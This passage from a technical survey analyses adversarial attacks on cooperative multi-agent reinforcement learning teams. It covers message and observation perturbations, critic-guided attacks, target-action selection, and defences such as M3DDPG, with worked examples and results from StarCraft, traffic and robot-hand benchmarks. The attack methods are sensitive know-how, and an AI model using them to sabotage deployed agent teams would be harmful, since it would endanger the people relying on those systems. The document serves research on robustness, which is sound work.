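This formula follows Standen and colleagues' description in words. Their printed equation has the largest Q_diff in the exponent instead of Q(a_w), so it doesn't give the probability of any action. Raising L_m amounts to a targeted attack on the worst action. This should have the greatest impact if it succeeds, but an action with a very low Q-value is usually hard to induce.

The weighted loss is a compromise that counts every action in proportion to its harm:

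L_w = Σₐ Q_diff(a) · log p(a) / Σₐ Q_diff(a)

The original action has a Q_diff of zero, so it contributes nothing to L_w. If the attacker could set the action probabilities freely while the weights stayed at their pre-attack values, L_w would be highest when each action's probability was proportional to its Q_diff.

The battle agent from above shows how the losses can disagree. Its Q_diff is 0 for attacking, 0.2 for retreating and 2.0 for standing still, so L_w gives retreating a weight of 0.09 and standing still 0.91. Suppose the attacker can choose among three perturbations, A, B and C, which lead to these probabilities and losses:

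| | p(attack) | p(retreat) | p(stand still) | Action taken | L_u | L_m | L_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | retreat | 2.30 | −3.00 | −2.74 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | attack | 0.69 | −0.73 | −1.02 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 | stand still | 1.27 | −0.82 | −0.86 |

The untargeted loss is highest for A, which makes the agent retreat, and the team loses 0.2. The maximum loss is highest for B. B gives standing still its highest probability, but attacking remains slightly more probable, so the agent still attacks and the team loses nothing. The weighted loss is highest for C, which makes the agent stand still, and the team loses 2.0.

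The weighted loss works best here because C is within reach. If C were out of reach, the weighted loss would also be highest for B, and only the untargeted attack would do any harm. The best loss therefore depends on which actions the budget puts within reach.

### Choosing the message, the victim and the moment

Standen and colleagues use the gradient of the chosen loss a second time, to decide where to attack. If agent i receives a message from agent j, the score of that message is the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss with respect to its entries:

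P(i, j) = Σₖ |∂L / ∂mᵢⱼ,ₖ|

where mᵢⱼ,ₖ is entry k of the message. The attacker ranks the messages that each agent receives and keeps the k highest scores. The victim is the agent for which these scores have the largest total, and the attack goes ahead only if that total exceeds a threshold φ.

The score linearly estimates how much the loss would rise if every entry of the message moved by one unit. With the untargeted loss, it predicts only whether the action will change, while the maximum and weighted losses are meant to make it also reflect how harmful the new action would be.

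### What the attacks achieved

The experiments used five small simulated environments. In the navigation game, three agents must find a location. In two versions of PredatorPrey, three predators hunt six prey. In two versions of TrafficJunction, up to 5 or up to 20 agents must cross intersections without colliding, and can only stop or go. One set of teams shared full observations as messages, while the other used Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), in which agents learn to send one of four short signals. Standen and colleagues attacked each combination of environment and message type at about 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps in an episode, which makes thirty scenarios. Every attack used 20 steps of PGD, with an ℓ₂ budget of 1 per message.

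The baseline attacks used the untargeted loss, picked messages at random, and chose victims and moments by simple rules based on the Q-values. The next table compares some of these baselines with the new attacks in TrafficJunction, for teams that shared observations and were attacked in about half of the steps. "Changed" is the share of attacked steps in which the victim's action changed.

| Attack | Small: changed | Small: reward | Large: changed | Large: reward |
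|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −1.3 | – | −28.2 |
| Maximum loss | 55% | −9.8 | 99% | −218.4 |
| Weighted loss | 54% | −8.8 | 99% | −210.6 |
| Strategically-Timed | 38% | −8.0 | 96% | −188.7 |
| Max-Min Ratio | 100% | −1.5 | 100% | −29.4 |
| Negative Skew | 100% | −1.6 | 100% | −29.5 |

Max-Min Ratio and Negative Skew changed the action every time but did almost no harm. In the small version, Strategically-Timed did far more damage than either, even though it changed far fewer actions. In the large version, the maximum loss raised the average number of collisions per episode from 0.14 to 18, while Max-Min Ratio raised it only to 0.16.

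The choice of replacement action can't explain these differences, because an agent with two actions has only one alternative. Any perturbation that raises one of the three losses also raises the other two, and L_m and L_w are the same function, which fits their similar results. But when Standen and colleagues used the untargeted loss in their own method, the reward in the large version was only −31.7.

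A likely explanation is the size of the gradient, which determines when and whom to attack. With two actions, the gradient of the untargeted loss L_u is the derivative of the Q-value difference multiplied by the probability of the less preferred action. For the maximum loss L_m, the derivative is multiplied by the probability of the preferred action. If an agent is 99% sure that it should stop, the factor is 0.01 for L_u and 0.99 for L_m. If it is only 51% sure, the factors are 0.49 and 0.51. L_u therefore favours moments when the agent has little preference between the actions, such as on an empty stretch of road, while L_m favours moments when a wrong move may cause a crash. Negative Skew measures how lopsided the Q-values are. With only two values, the result is always the same, so it can't distinguish one moment from another.

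The trade-off between harm and ease appears when agents have more than two actions. In navigation with shared observations, at the highest attack rate, the maximum loss changed 49% of the attacked actions and the weighted loss changed 62%, but the maximum loss lowered the reward further (from 1.56 without attack to 0.48, against 0.70 for the weighted loss). In the version of PredatorPrey with diagonal moves, the weighted loss changed more actions than the maximum loss and also did more harm, with a reward of 17.1 against 19.4. The untargeted loss with the same selection rule lowered the reward only to 26.7, from 35.6 without attack. In the version without diagonal moves, however, the untargeted loss did slightly more harm than the other two.

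Standen and colleagues report that their attacks had the most impact in half of the thirty scenarios, where they improved on the baselines by an average of 42%. No attack was best in every scenario. In large TrafficJunction at the highest attack rate, Strategically-Timed brought the reward down to −261, while the new attacks got no lower than −190. Ranking the messages was a more reliable improvement, doing at least as well as random selection in 29 of the 30 scenarios.

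RIAL teams were much harder to harm. In large TrafficJunction, the new attacks changed at most 2% of the victims' actions. In PredatorPrey and small TrafficJunction, no attack significantly changed the number of prey caught or collisions, and where the reward fell, it was because the team took longer. Standen and colleagues suggest a simple defence that might prevent even this modest harm, which is to replace every received message with the nearest valid one. RIAL signals are pairs such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which lie at least 2 apart, so a perturbation with a budget of 1 can move a signal at most halfway to another, and the replacement would restore the original.

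### When an attack helps the team

Some teams earned more reward under attack than without one. The navigation team that shared observations earned 1.56 without an attack and 2.04 when Strategically-Timed attacked a quarter of its steps. The RIAL team in the same game went from 0.68 to 1.38 under another baseline attack. At the highest attack rate, the same two attacks reduced the teams' rewards to 0.72 and 0.03, respectively.

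This should not happen if the Q-values are accurate. If an agent always takes the action with the highest expected return, replacing one or more of its actions can't raise the expected total. An attack could still help the team if the attacker chose when to act using information that the victim lacks. That is conceivable for RIAL, with its four signals, but less so for a team whose members share everything they observe. Standen and colleagues draw the more natural conclusion that their assumption of well-trained agents is inaccurate. They suspect that the teams had settled into local optima, where no small change improves their behaviour although better behaviour exists. For example, an agent that keeps circling the same few squares might reach its goal sooner if an attack changes one of its moves.

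The victim's Q-values are therefore an unreliable guide to harm for an attacker. If standing still would actually earn the battle agent's team 2.3 because it draws fire away from a wounded teammate, perturbation C helps the team, yet the weighted loss still ranks it first. The lowest Q-values, which the maximum loss relies on, may also be among the least accurate, because an agent in training mostly takes the actions it already prefers and rarely sees the results of the others.

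In QMIX teams, Q_diff is also hard to compare between agents, because training fits the mixed value Qₜₒₜ to the team's return and uses the individual Qᵢ only as inputs to the mixing network. Suppose that, over the relevant range, Qₜₒₜ changes by 0.1 for each unit change in agent 1's value and by 2 for each unit change in agent 2's. A Q_diff of 5 for agent 1 then lowers the estimated team return by 0.5, while a Q_diff of 1 for agent 2 lowers it by 2. An attacker who compares the agents' own Q-values would choose agent 1 and lower the estimated return by only a quarter as much as by attacking agent 2.

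## Following the gradient of the team's estimated value

A QMIX agent's own Q-values are a poor measure of how much its errors reduce the team's return. The centralised critic seems like a better measure because it estimates that return directly. An attacker with access to the critic can differentiate its estimate through each victim's actor back to the observation, then perturb the observation in the direction that lowers the estimate.

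### From the critic back to the observation

Suppose victim i has an actor μᵢ with continuous actions and takes action aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ + δᵢ) on seeing the perturbed observation. The chain rule gives

∂Q/∂δᵢ = (∂μᵢ/∂oᵢ)ᵀ · ∂Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ)/∂aᵢ

The second factor is the same as in the MADDPG update. The first measures how the victim's action changes with the observation, whereas the corresponding factor in MADDPG measures how the action changes with the policy's weights. MADDPG adjusts the weights to increase the estimated value, while the attacker adjusts the observation to decrease it.

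For example, an invented agent controls two joints of a robot and receives two features, x₁ and x₂. Its torques are a₁ = 3x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − 2x₂. The critic's derivatives with respect to the torques are 0.2 and 5, so the second joint matters far more. The derivatives with respect to the features are then

∂Q/∂x₁ = 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 5 = 5.6

∂Q/∂x₂ = 1 × 0.2 − 2 × 5 = −9.8

With a budget of 0.1, the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂. This changes the torques by −0.2 and −0.3 and reduces the estimated return by 1.54. An attack that maximises the action difference would move both features in the same direction, because the squared distance is then 0.17 instead of 0.13. The estimated return falls by 0.42 if both features go up and rises by 0.42 if both go down, although the action difference is the same in both cases.

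The derivative ∂Q/∂aᵢ also depends on the teammates' actions, so the attacker can take them into account. Doing so doesn't solve the problem in the two-agent game, where even the gradient of the true return led to two errors that cancelled each other out.

### Discrete actions

The chain breaks for a QMIX agent, which takes the action with the highest value:

uᵢ = argmax over u of Qᵢ(τᵢ, u)

As with FGSM, the derivative is zero almost everywhere, and where two actions tie for the highest value there is none at all.

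The usual way round this is again a softmax. *G2MAF* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for the opposite purpose, to improve a frozen team. Before the team acts, the method computes the critic's gradient with respect to the whole joint action and takes one small step up it. In StarCraft, the softmax turns each agent's scores for its legal actions into probabilities, which the critic receives in place of the actions. The method uses the gradient to shift the scores, and each agent takes the action with the highest new score. Zou and colleagues point out that an action changes only when two scores cross, so useful steps are larger than for continuous actions.

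An attacker could reverse the gradient's sign and continue the chain rule back to the observations. But the critic would then estimate the value of blended actions, such as 60% attacking and 40% retreating, that no agent can carry out. As the blend shifts from 60% attacking to 51%, the estimate may fall steadily while the agent keeps attacking. A critic trained only on whole actions also has no data on blends.

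Zou and colleagues improved the team's results in 20 of 24 settings, with average gains of 9.2% in the particle environments and 8.9% in StarCraft. They report results at the best step size for each setting, which inflates the gains somewhat. Still, the results are good evidence that a critic's gradient can be informative close to the team's usual actions, though an attacker may need to move further from them.

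### Why the estimate misleads an attacker

A critic learns from the joint actions the team has tried. Late in training, most of these are close to the team's good play. The agents that Guo and colleagues attacked with SAJA, for example, explored by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to actions between −1 and 1. The critic learned from a buffer of 5,000 experiences over 2 million time steps of training, so early mistakes had probably left the buffer long before training ended.

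Joint errors are rarer still. If each of three agents makes a large deviation in 5% of steps, independently of the others, all three do so together in only one step in 8,000. The attacker is looking for such combinations, and the critic has to extrapolate to them.

Searching for the lowest estimate makes the problem worse. If a thousand joint actions are all really worth 10 and the critic's errors vary, the search returns the one the critic underestimates most, so the attacker expects a large loss but causes none.

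A critic's gradient can also be wrong when its value estimates are nearly right. Suppose the true value of an action a is Q(a) and the critic estimates it as Q(a) + 0.1 · sin(100a). The estimate is never off by more than 0.1, but its slope can be off by 10, which may be enough to move the attacker's action in the wrong direction.

Zhang and colleagues found that using the critic left over from training to guide attacks on single agents was "sub-optimal or impractical in many cases". Robust Sarsa, their value-based attack that worked so well on Walker2d, doesn't rely on that critic. It is named after Sarsa, a standard method for estimating the action values of a given policy. This suggests that an attacker may do better with a value estimate made for the attack.

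Even with a perfect critic, the attack would be as short-sighted as the one-step attacker in the robot example, because the critic estimates value for a team that plays normally from the next step on.

### Why QMIX cannot represent errors that cancel

QMIX has a further limit that more data can't remove. Its estimate has the form

Qₜₒₜ(s, u) = f(Q₁(u₁), …, Qₙ(uₙ))

where f depends on the state but never falls when one of the agents' values rises. Let wᵢ be the action with the lowest Qᵢ among those the attacker can make agent i take. Now start from any reachable joint action u and replace u₁ with w₁, then u₂ with w₂, and so on. Each replacement lowers one agent's value or leaves it unchanged, so f cannot rise. It follows that

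Qₜₒₜ(s, w₁, …, wₙ) ≤ Qₜₒₜ(s, u₁, …, uₙ) for every reachable u

By QMIX's estimate, the worst joint action always consists of each agent's individual worst action. The attacker can search each agent's actions separately, which takes very little computation.

The result holds for the estimate whether or not it holds for the real task. Suppose QMIX could represent the two-agent game exactly, with 10 for matching choices and 0 for different ones. There are two cases:

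- If Q₁(right) ≥ Q₁(left), then Qₜₒₜ(right, left) ≥ Qₜₒₜ(left, left), which means 0 ≥ 10.
- If Q₁(right) ≤ Q₁(left), then Qₜₒₜ(right, right) ≤ Qₜₒₜ(left, right), which means 10 ≤ 0.

Both are impossible, so no choice of values and no mixing network will do.

QMIX's learned estimate instead depends on how the team plays. Suppose both agents normally choose left and each tries right 5% of the time. In 400 rounds, both choose left about 361 times, only one chooses right about 38 times, and both choose right about once. Among the estimates that satisfy the constraint, the one with the smallest squared error assigns 10 to both choosing left and assigns every other joint action their average reward, 10/39 or about 0.26. An attacker who trusts this estimate and picks the worst action for each agent separately will switch both to right. The attacker expects the team to earn about 0.26, but it earns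 10.

The constraint is harmless in the game with a backup, where the team earns 10 unless both agents choose right. Right is each agent's worst action, and switching both agents to it is the worst case for the team. An attacker who picks each agent's worst action separately finds this worst case immediately, even though the gradient at the starting point is zero.

### Imagining harmful teammates during training

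Critic gradients had an earlier use in defence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, proposed M3DDPG, a version of MADDPG in which each agent learns to do well even if all the others act to lower its return. The exact objective requires the minimum of agent i's critic over everyone else's actions at every update. With continuous actions and a neural critic, that is too expensive to compute, so M3DDPG takes a single step against the gradient:

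âⱼ = aⱼ − α · gⱼ/‖gⱼ‖, where gⱼ = ∂Qᵢ/∂aⱼ, for every agent j other than i

Agent i then learns as if the others had taken the actions âⱼ. The step size is α, and α = 0 gives ordinary MADDPG. Since M3DDPG changes the actions directly, it doesn't need to find observations that would produce them.

Li and colleagues designed the method mainly for opponents, but observed that smaller perturbations to teammates' actions could also improve the learned policies. They tested the method in four particle games that mix cooperation and competition. After training, they froze the agents and trained a new adversary to minimise their reward. The M3DDPG agents earned more than the MADDPG agents in all four games.

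Li and colleagues admit that a single step finds only a "locally worst situation", so the agents may still do badly against very different strategies. M3DDPG also computes every step from the same unperturbed joint action, so two imagined errors can cancel each other out, as in the two-agent game.

### SAJA

SAJA perturbs the observations first and then the actions. At every time step, it picks some victims at random and runs PGD on their observations to raise the loss

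L = −0.01 · Q(ŝ, a′) + 0.99 · ‖a′ − a⁰‖₂

Here ŝ is the perturbed state, a′ is the joint action that the agents choose after seeing it, and a⁰ is their original joint action. A second PGD search starts from a′ and changes the victims' actions directly, using the same loss with ŝ held fixed. Guo and colleagues included the action distance so that the attack would depend less on a possibly inaccurate critic. The weights are less unequal in effect than they look, because Q estimates a sum of rewards, while the average distance per victim rarely exceeded 0.4 in the team they examined.

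The experiments used predator-prey, with three agents chasing one prey or six agents chasing two. The attacker could change each state feature by up to 0.02 and each action component by up to 0.05, and each search took 20 steps. The table shows the average episode reward over 2,500 episodes when the attacker perturbs three agents. The random attacks move every feature or action component up or down by the full amount.

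| Team | No attack | Random, states | PGD, states | PGD, actions | Random, both | SAJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, FACMAC | 194.7 | 180.6 | 189.2 | 179.3 | 177.2 | 175.4 |
| 3 agents, MADDPG | 134.6 | 129.1 | 131.8 | 129.7 | 128.1 | 127.3 |
| 6 agents, FACMAC | 311.6 | 306.8 | 307.0 | 301.2 | 304.4 | 296.6 |
| 6 agents, MADDPG | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.8 | 34.4 | 34.0 | 33.5 |

Guo and colleagues attacked one, two or three agents in each of these four teams. SAJA did more harm than either of its halves alone in ten of the twelve combinations, but its largest effect was a drop of 9.9%. The six-agent MADDPG team, which had hardly learned the task, lost almost nothing. They attribute this to the lack of a useful gradient in a poorly trained team.

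Random noise on the states did more harm than PGD on the states in all twelve combinations, by 8.6 points for the three-agent FACMAC team in the table. The standard deviation of rewards between episodes is about 90, so if the episodes were independent, each average has a standard error of about 1.8. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 8.6 points, but it could easily explain SAJA's 1.8-point lead over random changes to both states and actions. SAJA's 7.9-point lead for the six-agent FACMAC team is more convincing.

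### The wrong state in the critic

A likely reason for the weakness of the state attack is that SAJA feeds the perturbed state ŝ to the critic, although the real state hasn't changed. The gradient then has two parts:

dQ(ŝ, μ(ŝ))/dŝ = ∂Q/∂ŝ + (∂μ/∂ŝ)ᵀ · ∂Q/∂a

The first part only shows which states have a lower value, and making the agents observe a worse state doesn't change the state they are actually in. The second part concerns the actions, which the attacker can influence.

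An invented robot shows how this can misdirect an attack. The robot has a battery charge of s = 1, and its value is 10s if it drives a distance a equal to its charge. Stopping short costs (s − a)², and running out of power costs 20(a − s)². The robot drives exactly as far as its observed charge allows, and the attacker can shift that observation by 0.1:

| Observed charge | Distance driven | Q(ŝ, a), as in SAJA | Q(s, a), with the real charge |
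|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 9.99 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 9.80 |

SAJA's critic term favours showing 0.9, which costs the robot 0.01. Showing 1.1 would cost it 0.20, or twenty times as much.

The same confusion appears in Guo and colleagues' proof for their one-step approach. They assume that the critic is never off by more than ε_Q and conclude that SAJA comes within 2ε_Q/(1 − γ) of the best attack over a whole episode. This bound implies that a perfect critic would reduce the gap to zero, but the delivery robots from the earlier example show that a gap can remain.

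The proof wrongly treats the perturbed state's value as the real state's value. It also drops a term as a "higher-order error", but that term is proportional to the difference between the team's value with and without the attack. A successful attacker makes this difference large, so the term can't be neglected.

### What the ablations and defences show

Guo and colleagues also tested each part of the loss separately, on five teams that had received defensive training. The mixed loss did the most harm in 12 of 15 combinations of team and number of victims, though by less than 0.2 points in three of them. The action distance alone did more harm than the critic alone in 10 of the 15.

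This seems to show that the critic is the less useful part, but the ablation may understate the critic's contribution to the attack. "Alone" here means that the other part had a weight of one millionth. When the search on the observations starts, the action distance is zero and has no well-defined gradient. If the software treats that gradient as zero, as is common, the critic term determines the first step. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so this step is full size however small the critic's weight is. The action distance then tends to push the actions further in the same direction.

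Guo and colleagues trained the defended teams with M3DDPG and with PAAD and ATLA, two methods that train a team on adversarially perturbed observations. In three-agent teams with every agent attacked, SAJA cut the reward of the undefended MADDPG team by 5.4% and the rewards of the three defended teams by 6.6% to 7.0%. Guo and colleagues conclude that better training can make a team more vulnerable because it gives the attacker more precise gradients.

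The evidence for that is weak. The differences are about two points of reward, which is within the noise, and the team trained with PAAD still earned more under attack than the undefended team (130.7 versus 127.3). For the six-agent FACMAC team, the drop stayed at 4.8% with PAAD and fell to 3.2% with ATLA.

### Attacks on teams with safety limits

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) compares critic-guided attacks with random noise and Maximal Action Difference. The teams learn to maximise a shared reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. The attacker tries to raise the cost without lowering the reward, so the results don't measure the worst case for the team return, but they do show how well a critic can guide an attacker towards a chosen kind of harm.

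Their Max-Cost attack runs PGD on the victims' observations to raise the cost critic's estimate Q_C(s, ã), where ã is the joint action that the perturbed observations produce. Unlike SAJA, it gives the critic the real state s. Max-Reward does the same with the reward critic, on the theory that actions with a high reward often lie close to the safety limit.

Zhu and colleagues' own attack, MinMax, takes into account that the other agents may make up for the victims' errors. It first chooses target actions a_M for the victims by solving

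max over a_M of min over ν of Q(s, a_M, a_U + ν), with ‖νʲ‖₂ ≤ ασʲ for every other agent j

Here a_U are the current actions of the agents that are not attacked, and ν is the change in those actions that would best counter the attack. The limit on ν depends on a chosen factor α and on σʲ, the standard deviation of agent j's actions. MinMax then searches for perturbations that bring the victims' actions as close as possible to the target actions. MinMax-C uses the cost critic, and MinMax-R uses the reward critic.

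The other agents can't respond within the same step, because their observations haven't changed. The minimum over ν stands in for what they may do at the next step. Zhu and colleagues found that including this minimum brought the predicted direction closer to the agents' real change of action.

MinMax also chooses the victims' actions jointly. Zhu and colleagues define the coupling between victims as the effect of changing all their actions together minus the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. In the two-agent game, changing both actions loses no reward and changing either one alone loses 10, so the coupling, measured in lost reward, is 0 − (10 + 10) = −20.

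In the main experiment, six agents control parts of two simulated robot hands that turn objects around each other. The team incurs a cost of 1 whenever a particular finger moves too far. The table shows the average cost per episode, with three randomly chosen victims and a budget of 0.06, for teams trained with four safe-learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | No attack | Random | Action difference | Max-Cost | Max-Reward | MinMax-C | MinMax-R |
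|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 9.4 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 16.2 | 20.8 | 15.8 | 26.3 | 23.6 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 39.7 | 42.2 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 50.1 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 97.6 | 122.6 | 117.9 | 129.8 | 122.5 |

The critic made the greatest difference for the MAPPO-Lag team, which never broke the limit under random noise or the action-difference attack. For the HASAC-Lag and MACPO teams, which often broke it even without an attack, random noise did more harm than Max-Cost. This may be because harmful perturbations are rare for a very safe team and common for a less safe one, so the attacker needs to search for them only when the team is very safe. However, random noise lowered the reward of the HASAC-Lag and MACPO teams (from 526 to 497 for MACPO), while Max-Cost left it slightly higher than without an attack, so the critic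 still helped the attacker avoid detection.

MinMax-C produced a higher average cost than Max-Cost in all twelve combinations of algorithm and number of victims. The gains were modest, and in four of the twelve the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero.

Following the cost critic didn't always raise cost the most. In the table, MinMax-R did more harm to the HASAC-Lag team than MinMax-C did. It also caused the highest cost for all four algorithms when Zhu and colleagues attacked a running half-cheetah that had to avoid moving obstacles.

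A larger budget didn't always make the attack stronger either. In the hand task, against WCMASAC teams with two or three victims, both versions of MinMax did the most harm at a budget of about 0.06 and less at some larger budgets. An optimal attacker can't do worse with a larger budget, because every perturbation allowed under the smaller one is still available. Unless the decline is due to chance, the search must have missed allowed perturbations that would have done more harm.

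## Choosing a harmful action first, then pushing the agent to it

An attack on a critic's estimate uses a single gradient to find both a harmful action and the perturbation that produces it. The first attack on a cooperative team, by Lin and colleagues, uses two steps instead. The attacker works out which action by the victim would hurt the team most, then looks for a perturbation that makes the victim choose it.

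### One victim in a team of five

The target was a QMIX team on the StarCraft map 2s3z, and the attacker could perturb the observations of only one of its five agents. Lin and colleagues list three obstacles:

- The team reward is hard to estimate, and so is the effect of one agent's wrong action on it. A wrong action may cost the team nothing.
- The models are not differentiable. The victim takes the action with the highest value and the game then computes the reward, so no gradient leads from the observation to the reward.
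- The observation has few features, so small changes to all of them add up to much less than they would in an image.

They compared plain FGSM with an attacker who makes the victim act at random. The team scored 28.7% under FGSM and 3.4% under random actions. These figures are almost certainly win rates, although the paper calls them rewards. The full reward is 20, so 28.7% of it would be 5.7, far below the 9.4 that the strongest attack left. Without an attack, the team won 98.9% of its battles according to the abstract and 99.80% according to the results table, a difference too small to affect the comparison.

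The comparison slightly favours the random attacker, because that attacker controls the victim's action directly and has no perturbation budget. Some of its actions may be impossible to induce with a small perturbation. But the actions follow no plan, and the team still loses about 25 more battles in every hundred. A random action can send a unit the wrong way mid-fight, whereas an untargeted gradient tends to replace the preferred action with one that the victim values almost as highly. The two armies on 2s3z are also identical, so the team will struggle to win if one of its five units contributes nothing.

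### Learning which action does harm

The attacker doesn't need a gradient of the team reward to learn which actions do harm. Lin and colleagues train a policy network by reinforcement learning to choose wrong actions for the victim. The network only has to try actions and observe what happens to the reward. They compared it with two simpler rules:

| How the attacker chooses the victim's action | Team reward |
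|---|---|
| Lowest value in the victim's own network | 10.52 |
| Lowest team value according to QMIX | 10.58 |
| Policy learned by reinforcement learning | 9.39 |

The victim's own values and QMIX's team value should lead to the same choice, because QMIX's team value never falls when one agent's value rises. The difference of 0.06 is therefore probably noise. The learned policy lowered the team's reward by 10.6 points instead of about 9.5, a 12% larger drop.

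That gain is modest, so the victim's Q-values were already a good guide to harmful actions in this task. However, they don't account for the effect of further attacks. A learned attack policy is trained on the results of its own repeated attacks, so it could learn to choose the bridge in the earlier delivery robot example.

The worst-case return may still be well below 9.39. A team that loses every battle still earns some reward for the damage it deals. On the same map, *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a reward of 5.32 for a QMIX team whose reward signal an attacker had corrupted. Under that attack, the agents fled from the enemy together. A single victim can't make its four teammates flee, so Lin and colleagues' attacker may not be able to push the return as low as 5.32. But that result shows that the return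 can keep falling after the win rate reaches zero.

### When the target action is out of reach

Choosing a very harmful target action is useless if no permitted perturbation makes the victim take it. Lin and colleagues found that changing one feature tended to move all of the victim's Q-values in the same direction. This makes sense in a battle, where a unit with more health has better prospects whatever it does next. The values may therefore change a lot while their order, and so the victim's action, stays the same.

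An invented example shows the difficulty. An agent values firing at 10.0 and running away at 9.0, and the attacker wants it to run. The table shows what happens if the attacker raises the agent's own health, the enemy's health or both by 0.1:

| Feature raised by 0.1 | Firing | Running away | Lead of firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Own health | 11.0 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Enemy's health | 8.9 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
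| Both | 9.9 | 9.5 | 0.4 |

Raising the agent's own health moves both values by at least 1.0 but closes the gap by only 0.2. Even with both changes, the agent keeps firing. If the values keep changing at the same rate, the attacker needs a budget of about 0.17 per feature to make the agent run, so a budget of 0.1 is not enough. The target action's value also has to exceed that of every other action. If the same changes raised the value of a third action faster, the agent might take that one instead.

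Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* that the perturbation method that Lin and colleagues used builds on the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). JSMA, which comes from image classification, uses derivatives to rate the input features and changes only a few of them, preferring those that raise the target's score and lower the scores of the alternatives.

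Neither feature in the example meets this condition alone, because each moves both values in the same direction. The pair does, because raising both features adds 0.5 to the value of running away and subtracts 0.1 from the value of firing. The common part of the two movements largely cancels out, leaving the difference between the actions. This is why Lin and colleagues perturb features in pairs.

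They also adapt the step size. In the example, changing the action would take 17 rounds with steps of 0.01. A single step of 0.5 would also change it, but with three times the necessary perturbation. An adaptive step can be large when the target action is far from becoming the agent's preferred action and small when it is close.

Their third change adds a penalty on distant targets, so the attacker accepts less harm for a better chance of success. The weighted loss from Standen and colleagues has the same effect.

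How often an attack can induce a chosen output depends heavily on the network and its input. Sun and colleagues picked random targets for a Pong agent and for an image classifier with a similar architecture, then ran 100 steps of PGD on each with ε = 0.005. The attack induced the target action in 100% of cases for the agent, but the target label in only 15% for the classifier. They attribute the difference to training, because a classifier learns to push the correct label's score above the others, while an agent trained by Q-learning only learns to predict returns, which may be nearly equal for several actions. Input size may also have contributed, since four stacked Atari frames contain about nine times as many values as each of the classifier's small colour images.

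A StarCraft agent with 96 features is likely to be harder to steer than the Pong agent. Defensive training can further shrink the set of actions an attacker can induce, sometimes to the original action alone. Sun and colleagues attacked an Atari BankHeist agent whose action provably stayed the same in over 98% of cases under any perturbation of up to 1/255. None of their attacks noticeably lowered its reward, because choosing a harmful action doesn't help an attacker who can't make the agent take it.

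### What the complete attack achieved

Using both steps, Lin and colleagues cut the team's average reward from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate to 0%. Targeted FGSM did less harm, leaving a reward of 11.63 and a win rate of 7.33%. The win rate under untargeted FGSM was 28.7%, so most of the improvement seems to come from giving the gradient a harmful target, and the rest from the better search for perturbations.

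Lin and colleagues measured the size of the perturbations by the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all features, which is hard to compare with the usual ℓ∞ limit on the change to each feature. FGSM with ε = 0.1 changes all 96 features and has an ℓ₁ size of 9.6. An attack that changes four features by 0.5 each has an ℓ₁ size of only 2, but it breaks an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. The win rate of 0% therefore doesn't show what an attacker could achieve with only small changes to each feature.

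Chen and colleagues later ran the same attack on larger QMIX teams, perturbing one fixed agent at every step. The largest change to any feature was between 0.15 and 0.23, depending on the map. The table compares the resulting win rates with those for two other attacks. Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI) directly controls the actions of one fixed agent. AdapAM, proposed by Chen and colleagues, perturbs observations and can choose a different victim at every step.

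| Map | Agents | No attack | Lin and colleagues' attack | AMI | AdapAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 8 | 100% | 32% | 25% | 0% |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 100% | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| bane_vs_bane | 24 | 100% | 43% | 36% | 22% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 94% | 47% | 39% | 28% |

The teams won far more often than the five agents on 2s3z had. Target actions that the attack couldn't induce probably explain only a small part of this. AMI doesn't have to induce the actions it chooses, yet the teams' win rates under it are only 7 or 8 percentage points lower. That gap is only a rough measure of how much damage unreachable targets prevent, because the two attacks choose their actions by different methods. A more likely reason for the higher win rates is that a single fixed victim matters less in a larger team.

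AdapAM uses the same two steps as Lin and colleagues. A policy trained by reinforcement learning picks a victim and an action ã, and an optimiser looks for an observation õ that induces it. Chen and colleagues' attacker has no access to the victims' networks, so the optimiser works on copies trained to imitate them. It minimises

‖o − õ‖ + max( max Z(a | õ) − Z(ã | õ), 0 )

where Z is the network's score for an action and the inner maximum runs over all actions other than ã. The second term is zero once the target has the highest score, and from then on the search only makes the perturbation smaller. Chen and colleagues credit this kind of search with a success rate of 100%. But the sum contains no upper limit on the perturbation, so it can reach targets that a fixed budget would rule out. Success on a copy doesn't guarantee success on the real victim either.

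*Towards Comprehensive Testing* also compares attacks on observations with attacks on actions for a QMIX team on 2s3z. The attack on observations reduced the team's win rate to 9.38% and its reward to 11.85, while the attack on actions reduced them to 0% and 10.07. This gap is much smaller than the one between plain FGSM and random actions, which again suggests that perturbations can do much of the harm that direct control can.

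### A director and an actor

Sun and colleagues used the division between choosing an action and inducing it to build a general attack on single agents, called Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD). The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, proposes how the victim should behave. The actor is an optimisation procedure that uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation that pushes the victim towards that behaviour. Unlike the actors in MADDPG, it isn't a trained policy.

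For a victim that always takes its highest-valued action, each time step goes as follows:

1. The director receives the true state s and names a target action â.
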